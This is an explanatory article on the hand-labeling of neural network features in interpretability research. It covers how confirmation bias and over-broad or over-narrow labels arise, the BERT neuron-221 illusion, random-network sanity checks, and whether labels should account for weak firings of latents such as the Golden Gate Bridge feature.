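# Confirmation bias and over-broad labels in naming neural network features by hand

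## How a person labels a latent, and what makes the label wrong

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It works internally with long lists of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain such networks, break those lists into smaller units and describe each unit in a few words. They usually do this by looking at texts on which the unit is active and guessing what the texts have in common. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, notice and weigh evidence in favour of a guess one already holds, can lead researchers to keep a bad description. A description can also be over-broad, meaning it covers far more text than the unit responds to.

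### Activations, sparse autoencoders and latents

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Studying activations one neuron at a time is difficult because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, a mix that no short phrase fits.

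A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few active units drawn from a large dictionary. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues,

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of activations at one token, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a fixed direction, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, which is never negative, is the amount of that direction present. Each unit $i$ of the dictionary is a latent. (Many papers, this one included, use the word "feature".) Training minimises the gap between $\mathbf{x}$ and the sum, plus a penalty on the amounts, and the penalty leaves most of them at exactly zero for any given token.

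Bricken and colleagues turned 512 neurons into 4,096 latents in the dictionary they studied most closely. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model at Anthropic, with dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents in each dictionary were active on a given token.

A latent fires on a text when its activation there is above zero, and a larger activation means stronger firing. Training does not attach a meaning to a latent, which is identified only by an index number such as 34M/31164353. Researchers later labeled that latent "Golden Gate Bridge".

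### From the examples to a phrase

Software usually runs a large corpus through the model and keeps the texts on which the latent fires most strongly, called its top examples. On the latent's page, the interpreter reads short excerpts with the firing tokens highlighted and looks for what they share. The interpreter may then type in a few sentences to see whether the latent fires on them, before writing a label, a short description of the latent.

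Templeton and colleagues describe one such case in unusual detail. In a small Python function with a misspelled variable, "rihgt", they noticed a latent that fired almost continuously from the misspelling onward. To check whether it was specific to Python, they tried similar bugs in C and Scheme, and it fired there too. They also tried misspelled English prose, in case it detected typos in general, but it did not fire. It did fire on code without any misspelling that divided by zero or passed invalid input to a function. After also looking through examples from the corpus, they labeled the latent "Code error". They added that they had not shown that it covered every kind of error in code, and that they suspected many other latents covered different kinds.

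Any of those trials could have changed the label, and two did change the working guess. Most labels are not tested this way, if only because a dictionary has thousands or millions of latents. Language models now write most labels. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists sixteen studies that describe parts of language models. People wrote the descriptions in only two of them, both on circuits, which are groups of units that together carry out a task. Researchers still label by hand mainly when they care about a few dozen particular units and want accurate labels for them.

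The evidence available to an interpreter depends on the page. The largest public collection is Neuronpedia, an open platform whose pages show a latent's top examples, the output tokens it makes more likely, the share of tokens on which it fires and a box for testing new text. On one page, the label is "documentation links and related topics", the promoted tokens include "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation", and the latent fires on 0.006 percent of tokens. Another page shows a latent from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with the label "various elements and attributes of software package documentation". A language model wrote this label, and it appears above the examples, so a person who wants to label the latent from scratch sees the suggested label first. The page shows "No Scores" where a measure of the label's quality would appear.

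The examples on the same page come from a corpus of 24,576 stretches of text, each 128 tokens long, or about 3.1 million tokens in total. A latent that fires on 0.006 percent of tokens would fire roughly 190 times there. An interpreter sees only a fraction of those firings, and seldom a random sample. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses at most twelve distinct excerpts per latent for annotation, ranked by their strongest firing and cut to 18 tokens on either side of the peak. It marks the peak and any stretch that reaches at least 60 percent of it, and leaves weaker firing unmarked. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a tool for studying text classifiers with users. The tool has a table that shows one top example per latent, next to a histogram of activation values and the rate at which the latent fires.

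Some displays show a wider range of examples. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, clicking a latent's number opens a larger random sample of its firings, and the pages of *Towards Monosemanticity* include examples from several levels of strength, which matters because weak firings can differ in content from strong ones. But a list of texts on which a latent fires, however long, omits the texts on which it doesn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, illustrate this problem with a latent whose examples are all harmful requests. Those examples can't show whether the latent fires on every harmful request.

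### The label as a rule

It helps to treat a label as a rule that divides a corpus in two, the texts that fit it and the texts that do not. Let $F$ be the set of texts on which the latent fires and $L$ the set of texts that fit the label. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\lvert L \cap F\rvert}{\lvert L\rvert}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\lvert L \cap F\rvert}{\lvert F\rvert}$$

A label's precision is the share of texts fitting the label that make the latent fire. Its recall is the share of texts making the latent fire that fit the label. Both depend on the corpus, since a label can predict the latent's firing exactly on news articles and very poorly on computer code.

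Suppose, to take an invented case, that a latent fires on 200 texts in some corpus, and that these are exactly the texts about subway delays. Four labels that an interpreter might write for it stand in the four possible relations to $F$, leaving aside a label that misses altogether:

| Label | Texts that fit | Fitting texts on which the latent fires | Precision | Recall | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
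| "subway delays" | 200 | 200 | 1 | 1 | $L$ equals $F$ |
| "public transport" | 5,000 | 200 | 0.04 | 1 | $L$ too large |
| "subway delays in New York" | 50 | 50 | 1 | 0.25 | $L$ too small |
| "delays in New York" | 400 | 50 | 0.125 | 0.25 | partial overlap |

For a latent that fires on subway delays, the label "public transport" is over-broad, "subway delays in New York" is over-narrow, and "delays in New York" is both. An interpreter who reads only firing texts may well catch the over-narrow label, because three quarters of those texts don't fit it. But all 200 firing texts are about public transport, so even reading every one gives no reason to prefer "subway delays" to "public transport". The broadest label, "text", has perfect recall for any latent, and its precision equals the share of texts on which the latent fires.

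The papers often use other terms for these two quantities, and the terms are easy to mix up. The definitions above treat the label as the detector of the latent's firing, which is also how the research group EleutherAI uses "precision" and "recall" when scoring machine-written labels. Bricken, Templeton and their colleagues treat the latent as the detector of the concept. Their "specificity" (when the latent is on, the concept is usually present) is therefore recall in our terms, and their "sensitivity" (when the concept is present, the latent is usually on) is precision.

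Real latents are messier than the subway example. The best-documented case is probably the Arabic-script latent of Bricken and colleagues, who chose it because a computer can test for Arabic script directly. They counted tokens rather than texts, and found that Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent fires. The label "Arabic script" therefore has a recall of 0.81. Its precision is also below 1. In a random sample, the latent did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic-script latent fired on them instead. So $L$ and $F$ overlap only partly, even in a case that Bricken and colleagues describe as cherry-picked for ease of analysis. Over 40 million tokens, they report a correlation of 0.74 between the latent's activity and the test for Arabic script. This is high, but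 it combines the two kinds of error and so cannot show which is larger.

For most labels no such test exists, and precision is then much harder to estimate than recall. A judge can estimate recall by deciding whether each firing text, already on the page, fits the label, but estimating precision requires a fair sample of texts that fit the label, which somebody has to find or write. Templeton and colleagues had a language model judge about 1,000 firings of each of four latents against its label, and found the strong firings highly consistent with the labels. They had more trouble testing precision because, they explain, it is difficult to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way, and a latent may stand for something narrower than its examples make apparent. As a basic check, they fed the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages,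 and the Golden Gate Bridge latent fired strongly each time. This is good evidence that the latent does not depend on English wording, though that sentence is about as central an example of the concept as one could pick.

Tian and colleagues avoided the problem with a test that needs no label. They sampled 10,000 latents from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and kept the 2,061 that fired often enough and still fired on shortened excerpts. For each latent, they gave a language model fifteen excerpts on which it fired and had the model write ten new texts of the same kind. They then counted how many of the ten made the latent fire. Most latents did well, but of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated interpretability test, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

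Tian and colleagues checked whether the new texts were poor imitations. They mixed 62 generated texts that had failed to set off their latents with genuine firing texts and texts written for unrelated latents. Human judges, who did not know which was which, compared each text with real examples. They rated 79 percent of the failures indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 percent of the genuine firing texts.

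Eighty-two of 1,347 latents is about 6 percent, but the true share could be different, since the filter removed four latents in five and may, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge, favour simpler ones. An interpreter can describe the examples for one of the 82 faultlessly and still give it an over-broad label. The problem then lies partly with the latent, and there may be no short phrase that matches $F$. One known cause, mentioned by Tian and colleagues, is that a latent for mathematics can fail to fire wherever a narrower latent for algebra fires, which resembles what happened with the Arabic article. The accurate label would be "mathematics, except where it is algebra", which an interpreter would not arrive at from the examples.

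### Where the phrase goes afterwards

Errors in labels matter more because much later work relies on the label alone, not on the latent's examples. Neuronpedia's search covers more than 50 million latents and other vectors, and one way to search them is to compare a query with the text of their labels. A badly labeled latent then turns up for the wrong query or is missing from the results for the right one.

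The dependence on labels is most visible in circuit diagrams. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw graphs of the steps by which a model arrives at an answer. The nodes are units of a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but reproduces what part of the network computes instead of reconstructing its activity. The researchers label these units by hand, sometimes starting from machine-written labels, though they generally found human ones more reliable. They then merge units with similar roles into boxes. For example, three units that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts become one box. Readers of the interactive version can hover over a box to see the examples, but the argument in the text moves from label to label.

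In a later review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that Gemma 2 2B, given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, first activates "Texas" units and then "Say Austin" units. This claim about two-step reasoning holds only as far as "Texas" is the right name for the first group. Checking takes time, since according to *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* an experienced person needs about two hours to analyse a single prompt, and by the time of the review people had generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

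Ameisen and colleagues defend the practice, saying that even imperfect labels let them find significant structure in the graphs. They test their conclusions by suppressing a group of units and watching what changes downstream. Such tests catch some bad labels, but they are less good at catching labels that are too broad or too narrow. When Templeton and colleagues set their "transit infrastructure" latent to five times its maximum activation, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. That result is consistent with the label, but it would be equally consistent with "bridges".

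In other work the label is itself the finding. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier research that used latents to generate hypotheses about data, in which a latent labelled "mentions issues related to food safety" predicted lower restaurant ratings. If that latent fires only on accounts of food poisoning, the research has linked lower ratings only to food poisoning. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of AI agents that use software tools, reports short labels as anchors for its interpretation. It both derives and checks each label using the latent's strongest firings, which leaves precision untested. The same gap would be more serious in a safety monitor built on the "harmful requests" latent that Tian and colleagues imagine. If the label had low precision, most harmful requests would not activate the latent, and an operator who had only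 the label would have no reason to expect that.

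## Guessing a pattern from the strongest examples

The ten or so top examples that an interpreter reads share many things, such as topic, genre, tone, sentence structure and punctuation. The latent may respond to one of these, to several together, or to something the interpreter hasn't noticed, and the interpreter can seldom tell which from the examples alone.

### Why some pattern nearly always fits

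Even sentences picked at random often seem to have a theme. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a reader can recognise 100 unrelated properties, that each occurs in 5 percent of the sentences in a corpus, and that the reader calls a property a pattern when at least three sentences out of ten have it. For any one property, the chance of this in ten random sentences is

$$P(X \ge 3) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.05^k\, 0.95^{10-k} \approx 0.0115$$

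which is small. But the chance that at least one of the 100 properties reaches three is $1 - (1 - 0.0115)^{100}$, or about 69 percent.

A pattern that covers most of the ten examples by luck alone is probably a broad one. A property found in half of all sentences, such as the past tense, would cover seven or more in 17 percent of random sets of ten, while a property found in 5 percent of sentences would almost never cover that many.

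An interpreter with dozens of latents to label has good reason to stop at the first property that fits most of the strongest examples. Two or three texts may not fit, but the interpreter can easily excuse them by supposing that the latent is noisy or that the texts fit if read loosely.

Psychologists have found that trying to explain encourages this. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) had 240 people learn to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two categories. Each vehicle had its own colour, so participants could memorise which category each colour belonged to. The categories also followed a broader pattern, with one suited to cold climates and the other to warm ones. For half of the participants, two of the ten vehicles in each round broke this pattern. After each guess, participants saw the right answer, then either explained why the vehicle might belong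 to its category or said aloud whatever they were thinking.

When the pattern had exceptions, 52 percent of the people who explained failed to get all ten right within the fifteen rounds allowed, compared with 25 percent of those who thought aloud. The explainers learned the climate features better and the individual colours worse. In a second experiment, 164 people learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity. The comparison group did not explain the answers while studying but expected to do so later. Again, explaining increased errors when the patterns had exceptions, but it had no significant effect when they had none. Both groups expected to give explanations, so a hint that there was something to explain is unlikely to account for the result.

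In an earlier conference paper with a similar charity task, *Explaining drives the discovery of real and illusory patterns*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder found that the harm faded over four rounds of practice. Practice may help less with labeling, because their participants learned the right answer after every guess and saw the same exceptions repeatedly, whereas an interpreter typically reads a list once and nobody corrects the label.

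### Neuron 221

The best-known demonstration of the problem in a language model concerns ordinary neurons and predates the use of sparse autoencoders on such models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a Google model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each position in the list as a neuron, ranked sentences by their value at that position, and read the ones at the top.

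Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The neuron seemed to respond to song titles, or perhaps to that way of phrasing a question. But in 58,645 passages from Wikipedia, the sentences that most strongly activated the same neuron in the same model opened with dates and reported events, such as talks about a football stadium in June 2006, an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940, and a record contract for the band Queen in August 2010. In 198,085 sentences from online novels, the top sentences described characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

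The neuron was the same in all three corpora, but an interpreter with only one of them could have labelled it "questions about songs", "dated historical events" or "small physical actions", depending on the corpus, and the examples would have supported the label.

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues needed to know how often people find patterns where there is no reason to expect any. They used two controls. One was a set of ten sentences drawn at random from a corpus. The other was a random direction. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of numbers for a sentence, its score along a direction $\mathbf{v}$ is

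$$\langle \mathbf{x}, \mathbf{v} \rangle = \sum_{i=1}^{768} x_i v_i$$

For neuron 221, $\mathbf{v}$ is 1 in position 221 and 0 everywhere else. A random direction has arbitrary values in every position, so it mixes all the neurons and doesn't correspond to any single unit of the network, but it still has ten top sentences.

Two of the researchers read each set of ten sentences and noted any property of content or form that at least three of the sentences shared. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether the set was top-activating or random.

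| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both readers found a pattern | Neither did | Readers split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Random directions | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

The patterns in top sentences were more frequent and also covered more of the ten sentences, averaging 6.8 for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with about 5 for random sets.

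But most people who label a unit work alone, and the last row understates the problem for them. When each reader's verdict is counted separately, readers reported a pattern in 19 of 58 readings of random sets (about a third) and in 42 of 50 readings of neurons' top sentences. A lone reader who sees a pattern therefore has some evidence that the sentences are not a random draw (the odds rise by a factor of about 2.6). But the pattern is no evidence that the unit is special, because single readers found patterns for random directions slightly more often than for neurons.

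Bolukbasi and colleagues grouped descriptions that meant the same thing and counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four corpora (the fourth was a second, random sample of Wikipedia). The sample of neurons is small, and it isn't clear how many this average covers, because the counts for the separate corpora in the main results add up to 25 and seem to include each neuron only once. The random-direction result doesn't depend on this average.

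### Three sources of the illusion

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources, and only one of them is purely human error.

The first is that each corpus covers a narrow range of English. For most pairs of corpora, a simple classifier could identify with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from, using only the 768 numbers. So the top sentences in each corpus come from different regions of the space and need not resemble one another. They also need not activate the neuron equally strongly. The ranges of the same neuron's top ten activations in two corpora overlapped in only 38 percent of cases.

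This explains why the pattern changes from one corpus to the next, but not why a pattern appears at all. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the pattern itself to local clusters. BERT places sentences with similar content near each other, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction are likely to be neighbours, and they may share a trait that the direction doesn't measure.

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this idea by comparing the similarities among the ten top sentences with the similarities between each top sentence and its ten nearest neighbours in the whole space. If the top ten all come from one neighbourhood, the two distributions should overlap. The overlap score averaged 0.026 for directions in which readers had found a pattern and 0.010 for the others. Both scores are close to zero, and although the difference is statistically significant across all corpora combined (p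 = 0.0004), it is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold in either of the two Wikipedia corpora alone. They also concede that a high score could come from either a local cluster or a concept that holds throughout the space. They argue that if a neuron's pattern changes with the corpus, it can't be a concept of that kind, which seems right.

A few unusual sentences also kept reappearing. On Quora, the 1 percent of sentences farthest from the rest filled 48 percent of all the top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top sentence 56 times. An interpreter reading through many neurons would keep seeing the same sentences and might take them as confirming an earlier idea. Still, the illusion persisted whether the researchers removed the most distant 1 percent of sentences or 10 percent.

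Annotator error is the third source. The six annotators found between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction on average (one direction can have several patterns). The annotator with the highest rate reported 40 patterns in 25 directions, while another reported 23 in 40. They did not all judge the same sets, so some of this spread may reflect the material. The material is unlikely to explain all of it, because two readers of the same random set often disagreed.

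Careful reading helps only with annotator error. In the other two cases, the ten sentences do share the pattern, so a second reader would probably see it too. Agreement between readers is evidence that the examples share a pattern, but it does not establish that the unit responds to that pattern.

BERT's neurons do carry some stable information. For 915 common tokens, Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single corpus, this happened for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. It happened in all four corpora for 1.9 percent of pairs, far more than chance would give in four corpora at once. The tokens involved most often were the quotation mark and words such as "can", "is" and "are". Readers reported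 quotation marks as a pattern in some sets, but few people looking for a theme in ten sentences would notice how often "can" or "is" appears.

### How far this applies to sparse latents

Sparse latents differ from BERT's neurons in two ways that should weaken the illusion. Each neuron in the experiment had one value for a whole sentence, so readers had to guess which part mattered, whereas a latent's page highlights the tokens where it fires. A neuron also has ten top sentences in any corpus, even if it responds to nothing in particular there. A latent is zero on most tokens, so its list of top examples will be short or empty in a corpus that doesn't contain its subject.

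Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, provide direct evidence that people can see what a latent's examples have in common. Their test requires no label. The reader sees five short excerpts and has to pick the odd one out. The latent fires at a similar strength on four of them and does not fire on the fifth, where the software highlights random tokens as a disguise. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time.

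Paulo and Belrose took the test on 56 latents from SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They were right 65 percent of the time on average, and 78 percent of the time on the strongest firings. They scored above 80 percent on a third of the latents and below 30 percent on one in seven. So for most of these latents, the examples have something in common, which would be hard to explain if readers were imagining the pattern.

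The test doesn't show whether latents are free of the illusion, though. Paulo and Belrose didn't compare them with neurons or random directions. (Bricken and colleagues did make a blinded comparison of latents with neurons.) Random directions in BERT might also have scored well, since their top sentences shared real properties too. And the excerpts all came from one corpus, so a latent could still have scored highly even if its top examples would be completely different in another corpus.

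In another of their experiments, the latent fired on all five excerpts, but four came from one tenth of its activation range and the fifth from a different tenth. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, had to pick the odd one out. When the four were among the strongest firings and the odd one among the weakest, it succeeded 51 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. If these latents detected a single thing, weak and strong firings would look alike and the model would do no better than chance. A guess that fits the top examples may therefore describe the weaker firings badly. The latent's label would then likely be too narrow, with high recall among the strongest texts in one corpus and lower recall everywhere else.

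### Networks that have learned nothing

The random directions in BERT raised the possibility that a clear pattern is weak evidence of what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about latents. A transformer is the kind of network behind current language models, and its internal numbers are random before training. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ordinary Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of several randomised versions of the same models.

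One version used the model as it was before training. Another replaced all the trained numbers with random ones of the same average size and spread. A third kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each token in the model, and randomised the rest. A stricter control kept the whole model trained but fed it fresh random noise in place of each token, so that the same word produced a different input each time it appeared.

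For 100 latents from each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B read examples and wrote a label. To score the label, the same model then judged from it alone whether the latent fired on the highlighted tokens in new excerpts. For the largest model studied, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while scores for the noise control were near chance. In smaller models the randomised versions scored relatively lower, and Heap and colleagues point out that Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference in a one-layer model.

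Untrained networks can produce latents that are easy to describe because the input text already has structure. Each time the word "papers" appears, a random network receives the same list of numbers and transforms it in the same way, so an autoencoder can devote a latent to "papers". In the randomised models, Heap and colleagues found many such latents, which tended to fire on only one or a few tokens. In the trained models, latents in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, and some of these still had labels that fitted well, but this difference barely affected the scores.

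The result undermines the inference from "these examples have a clear theme" to "the model uses this concept", whoever reads the examples. It isn't evidence that people see patterns that aren't there, because no person read the latents for the comparison. Someone who labeled the "papers" latent 'the word "papers"' would be correct, and would be wrong only if they concluded that the network had learned something about papers. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

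Their examples also show how a label can go beyond a simple pattern. One latent of an untrained model fires on the word "trainers" in its three top examples, which are about trainers at a tennis club, training simulators and Asics shoes. The machine-written label begins with nouns for people who train others, then adds units of measurement and abbreviations for technical standards. Another latent fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", a lighting company's name and "Tony Stark", but its label describes people or entities with authority over something. A human interpreter might well do better on these, because the highlighted word is the same each time. But for a latent that fires on "tasks", the first two examples come from pages about earning a cryptocurrency called Groestlcoin, and the third is about mitochondria. Someone who read the first two for their subject could easily have labeled it a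 cryptocurrency latent.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained (mainly Gemma 2 2B) and instead fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values or constrained them to stay near those values. In the version that did best, each latent's direction had to stay close to a random starting point, while the rest of the autoencoder could learn freely. GPT-4o-mini wrote labels for the latents, then used those labels to predict whether the latents fired on new texts. It was right 88 percent of the time for that version and 90 percent for a fully trained autoencoder of the same design.

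The near-tie is limited evidence because it came from a version of the autoencoder whose firing patterns could still adapt to the model. When Korznikov and colleagues held fixed the half that determines which texts make a latent fire, only about 30 percent of the latents scored above 70 percent.

They also read examples themselves and reported that many latents in the constrained autoencoders stood for abstract ideas, such as kindness or future deadlines. Heap and colleagues found single-word latents instead, perhaps because the language model here was a trained one. But they read only the best-scoring latents, and they do not mention blinding or random sets of texts. Judging by the BERT figures, readers under these conditions would find themes in a fair number of sets whatever the sets contained. Their observation is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than the scores.

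### Before settling on a guess

The simplest precaution is to look at more than one corpus, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) did this for a latent in Llama 3.1 8B that had been labelled from a dataset about hallucination (a model stating things that its sources don't support). The researchers ran 10,000 samples from a collection of chatbot conversations through the model and found that the strongest examples there also fitted the label. This is only one latent, and the people who judged the fit already knew the label. The check is still useful, since neuron 221 would have failed it immediately.

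Using a mixed corpus instead takes less work but is less reliable. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a study of ordinary neurons that promote a particular next word, drew its examples from the Pile, a large collection of many smaller datasets. It reports that each set of top examples came from at least two of these datasets, but acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations arose only in one kind of text. Since activations can run higher in one dataset than in another, a single ranked list may come mostly from one source even in a mixed corpus. Listing the top ten examples from each source separately avoids this problem.

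Sets of randomly chosen texts can measure how readily the reader finds themes. Someone else, or a short script, can mix these sets, unmarked, into the queue of latents. The texts should come from the same corpus as the real examples, because texts from a corpus about a few subjects will share themes anyway. They also need false highlights, like the ones Paulo and Belrose put in their odd excerpts, or the reader will spot them immediately. If the reader finds a theme in a third of the random sets, a theme in a latent's examples deserves correspondingly less trust. Thirty sets give only a rough estimate, since finding themes in ten of them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17 to 50 percent.

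Comparing a latent's top examples with those for random directions shows whether the latent is more coherent than an arbitrary direction in the same network. This comparison is worth making when the research depends on the latent being a meaningful unit. If an interpreter only wants a good description of when the latent fires, random sets of examples are probably enough.

The last precaution is to write down two rival guesses before testing either. The experiments above did not try this, so the case for it rests on reasoning. An unwritten guess can change to suit the results. "Songs" becomes "songs and films" after one surprising activation, then "popular culture", and the interpreter may feel that the original idea was right all along. Writing down a second guess also makes it harder to stop at the first property that fits. The experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest looking for a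 second guess by noting what is particular to each text before trying to explain the whole list.

The two guesses should both fit the examples but disagree about some other text. For neuron 221 on Quora, they might be "questions about songs" and "questions that ask what something means". "Who wrote this song?" fits only the first, and "What is the meaning of this proverb?" only the second. The same method works for a latent that Heap and colleagues list from the trained Pythia model. Its three top examples mention an Economic Development Transportation Fund, an Economic Development Authority and an Economic Development Corporation, and it fires on "Development" each time. The machine-written label is about economic concepts, growth and business in general. A rival guess is that the latent responds to the word "Development" in the name of an official body. A sentence about rising wages and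 one about a Child Development Agency would test which guess fits better. Typing each into the test box takes a few seconds.

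## Choosing how broad the label should be

An interpreter who has guessed the right idea still has to decide how broad the label should be. If a latent fires most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, the labels "Golden Gate Bridge", "San Francisco landmarks" and "landmarks" all fit its strongest examples. Interpreters who read only strong firings can easily choose a label that is too narrow. Limiting labels to two or three words may make them too broad, because a short phrase leaves little room for conditions.

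### The weaker firings of the Golden Gate Bridge latent

Templeton and colleagues checked weak firings as well as strong ones against the label "Golden Gate Bridge". Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, rated from 0 to 3 how well the label matched each text, and the researchers checked some examples by hand.

| Rating | How the label relates to the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole text, compared with ordinary internet text |
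| 1 | Only vaguely related, or related to something far from the highlighted words |
| 2 | Loosely related to the highlighted words, or related to the text near them |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the highlighted words |

The strongest firings were essentially all references to the bridge. The ratings fell as the firing weakened, and the weaker firings included other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. The transit infrastructure latent behaved similarly, firing strongly on trains, ferries and tunnels, and weakly on assembly instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts.

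According to *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, this pattern is also common in latents from text classifiers. One such latent fires most strongly on text about spacecraft. Its weaker firings include the word "shuttle" in a text that isn't about space and "Enterprise" as the name of an aircraft carrier.

Templeton and colleagues list several possible explanations for weak firings, and the right label depends on which is true. If the strength of firing reflects the model's confidence that a text is about the bridge, the narrow label is right. If the latent responds weakly to related ideas, that label is too narrow. Weak firings could also come from interference between latents with overlapping directions, or from flaws in the autoencoder, and no label should cover those. The Golden Gate Bridge latent looks like a case of related ideas, since many of its weak firings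 are on text about landmarks. The spacecraft latent may respond partly to the words themselves, since "shuttle" and "Enterprise" can name spacecraft but don't in those two texts.

Every text in this test made the latent fire, so changing the label to "landmarks" would probably have raised the ratings of many weak firings with no penalty. The comparison with ordinary internet text helps guard against a label as empty as "text", but not against one that is moderately too broad. *SAEVerbalizer* also uses a machine judge to compare labels with firing texts, and the prompt includes a warning to be conservative about vague labels such as "things", "terms" and "important words".

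*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) applies the same four categories in the opposite direction. The researchers started from a label, "mentions of coffee and related terms", chose several sentences to fit each category, and measured how strongly the latent fired on them. Both the average and maximum activation rose from each category to the next. Because the researchers chose the sentences based on the label, this kind of test can show that a label is too broad. But an average can obscure individual sentences about coffee on which the latent did not fire.

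### How much the weak firings matter

The 2024 forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming a latent "Golden Gate Bridge" after its strongest examples, which it compares to calling water "the drowning liquid". The post argues that the name describes the latent well only at very high activations, and estimates from Anthropic's graph that these made up less than 10 percent of the total. According to the post, the machine judge would have rated a typical activation irrelevant to the bridge.

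If the estimate is right, the label's recall over all firings may be below 0.1. This figure is very rough because it was judged by eye rather than counted. But the general claim that the name fits strong firings much better than weak ones agrees with what Templeton and colleagues reported.

In the comments under the post, a reader agreed that researchers shouldn't interpret latents by their maximum activation, but replied that strength still matters. Removing weak firings harms the model's predictions less than removing strong ones, the reader said, without giving figures. Templeton and colleagues make a similar argument, that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. The reader suggested weighting each firing by its strength, which gives

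$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_{t \in L \cap F} f(t)}{\sum_{t \in F} f(t)}$$

where $f(t)$ is the strength of firing on text $t$. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a latent fires on 100 texts. Ten are about the bridge and have a strength of 10, and the other 90 are about something else and have a strength of 1. Ordinary recall is 0.10, while weighted recall is 100/190, or about 0.53. The narrow label does much better on the weighted measure, although it still leaves out almost half of the latent's total activity.

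The right measure depends on what the label is for. When Templeton and colleagues forced the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to identify as the bridge. Weak firings matter little for that use, and the post's author accepts the label for that purpose. The author's counterexample is a safety system that shuts a model down whenever its "Code error" latent fires too much. It would raise many false alarms, and a higher threshold would reduce them only by missing some real errors. The reader who defended strong firings had a similar worry about circuits. If a later latent combines the Golden Gate Bridge latent with another one, a researcher who understands only the strong firings can't explain what the combination does when both fire weakly.

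Widening the label to "landmarks" would cover the weak firings, but probably also a great many landmarks on which the latent never fires. A better label describes the strong and weak firings separately, as in "Golden Gate Bridge; weakly, other landmarks and bridges". The word "especially" can make the same distinction. When Templeton and colleagues judged whether machine-written labels picked out particular concepts, they decided that "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just barely count as a label for Feynman, while the same phrase with "such as" would not. The forum post also suggests displaying what share of all firings each group of examples represents, so that an interpreter could see immediately that the top group was a small minority.

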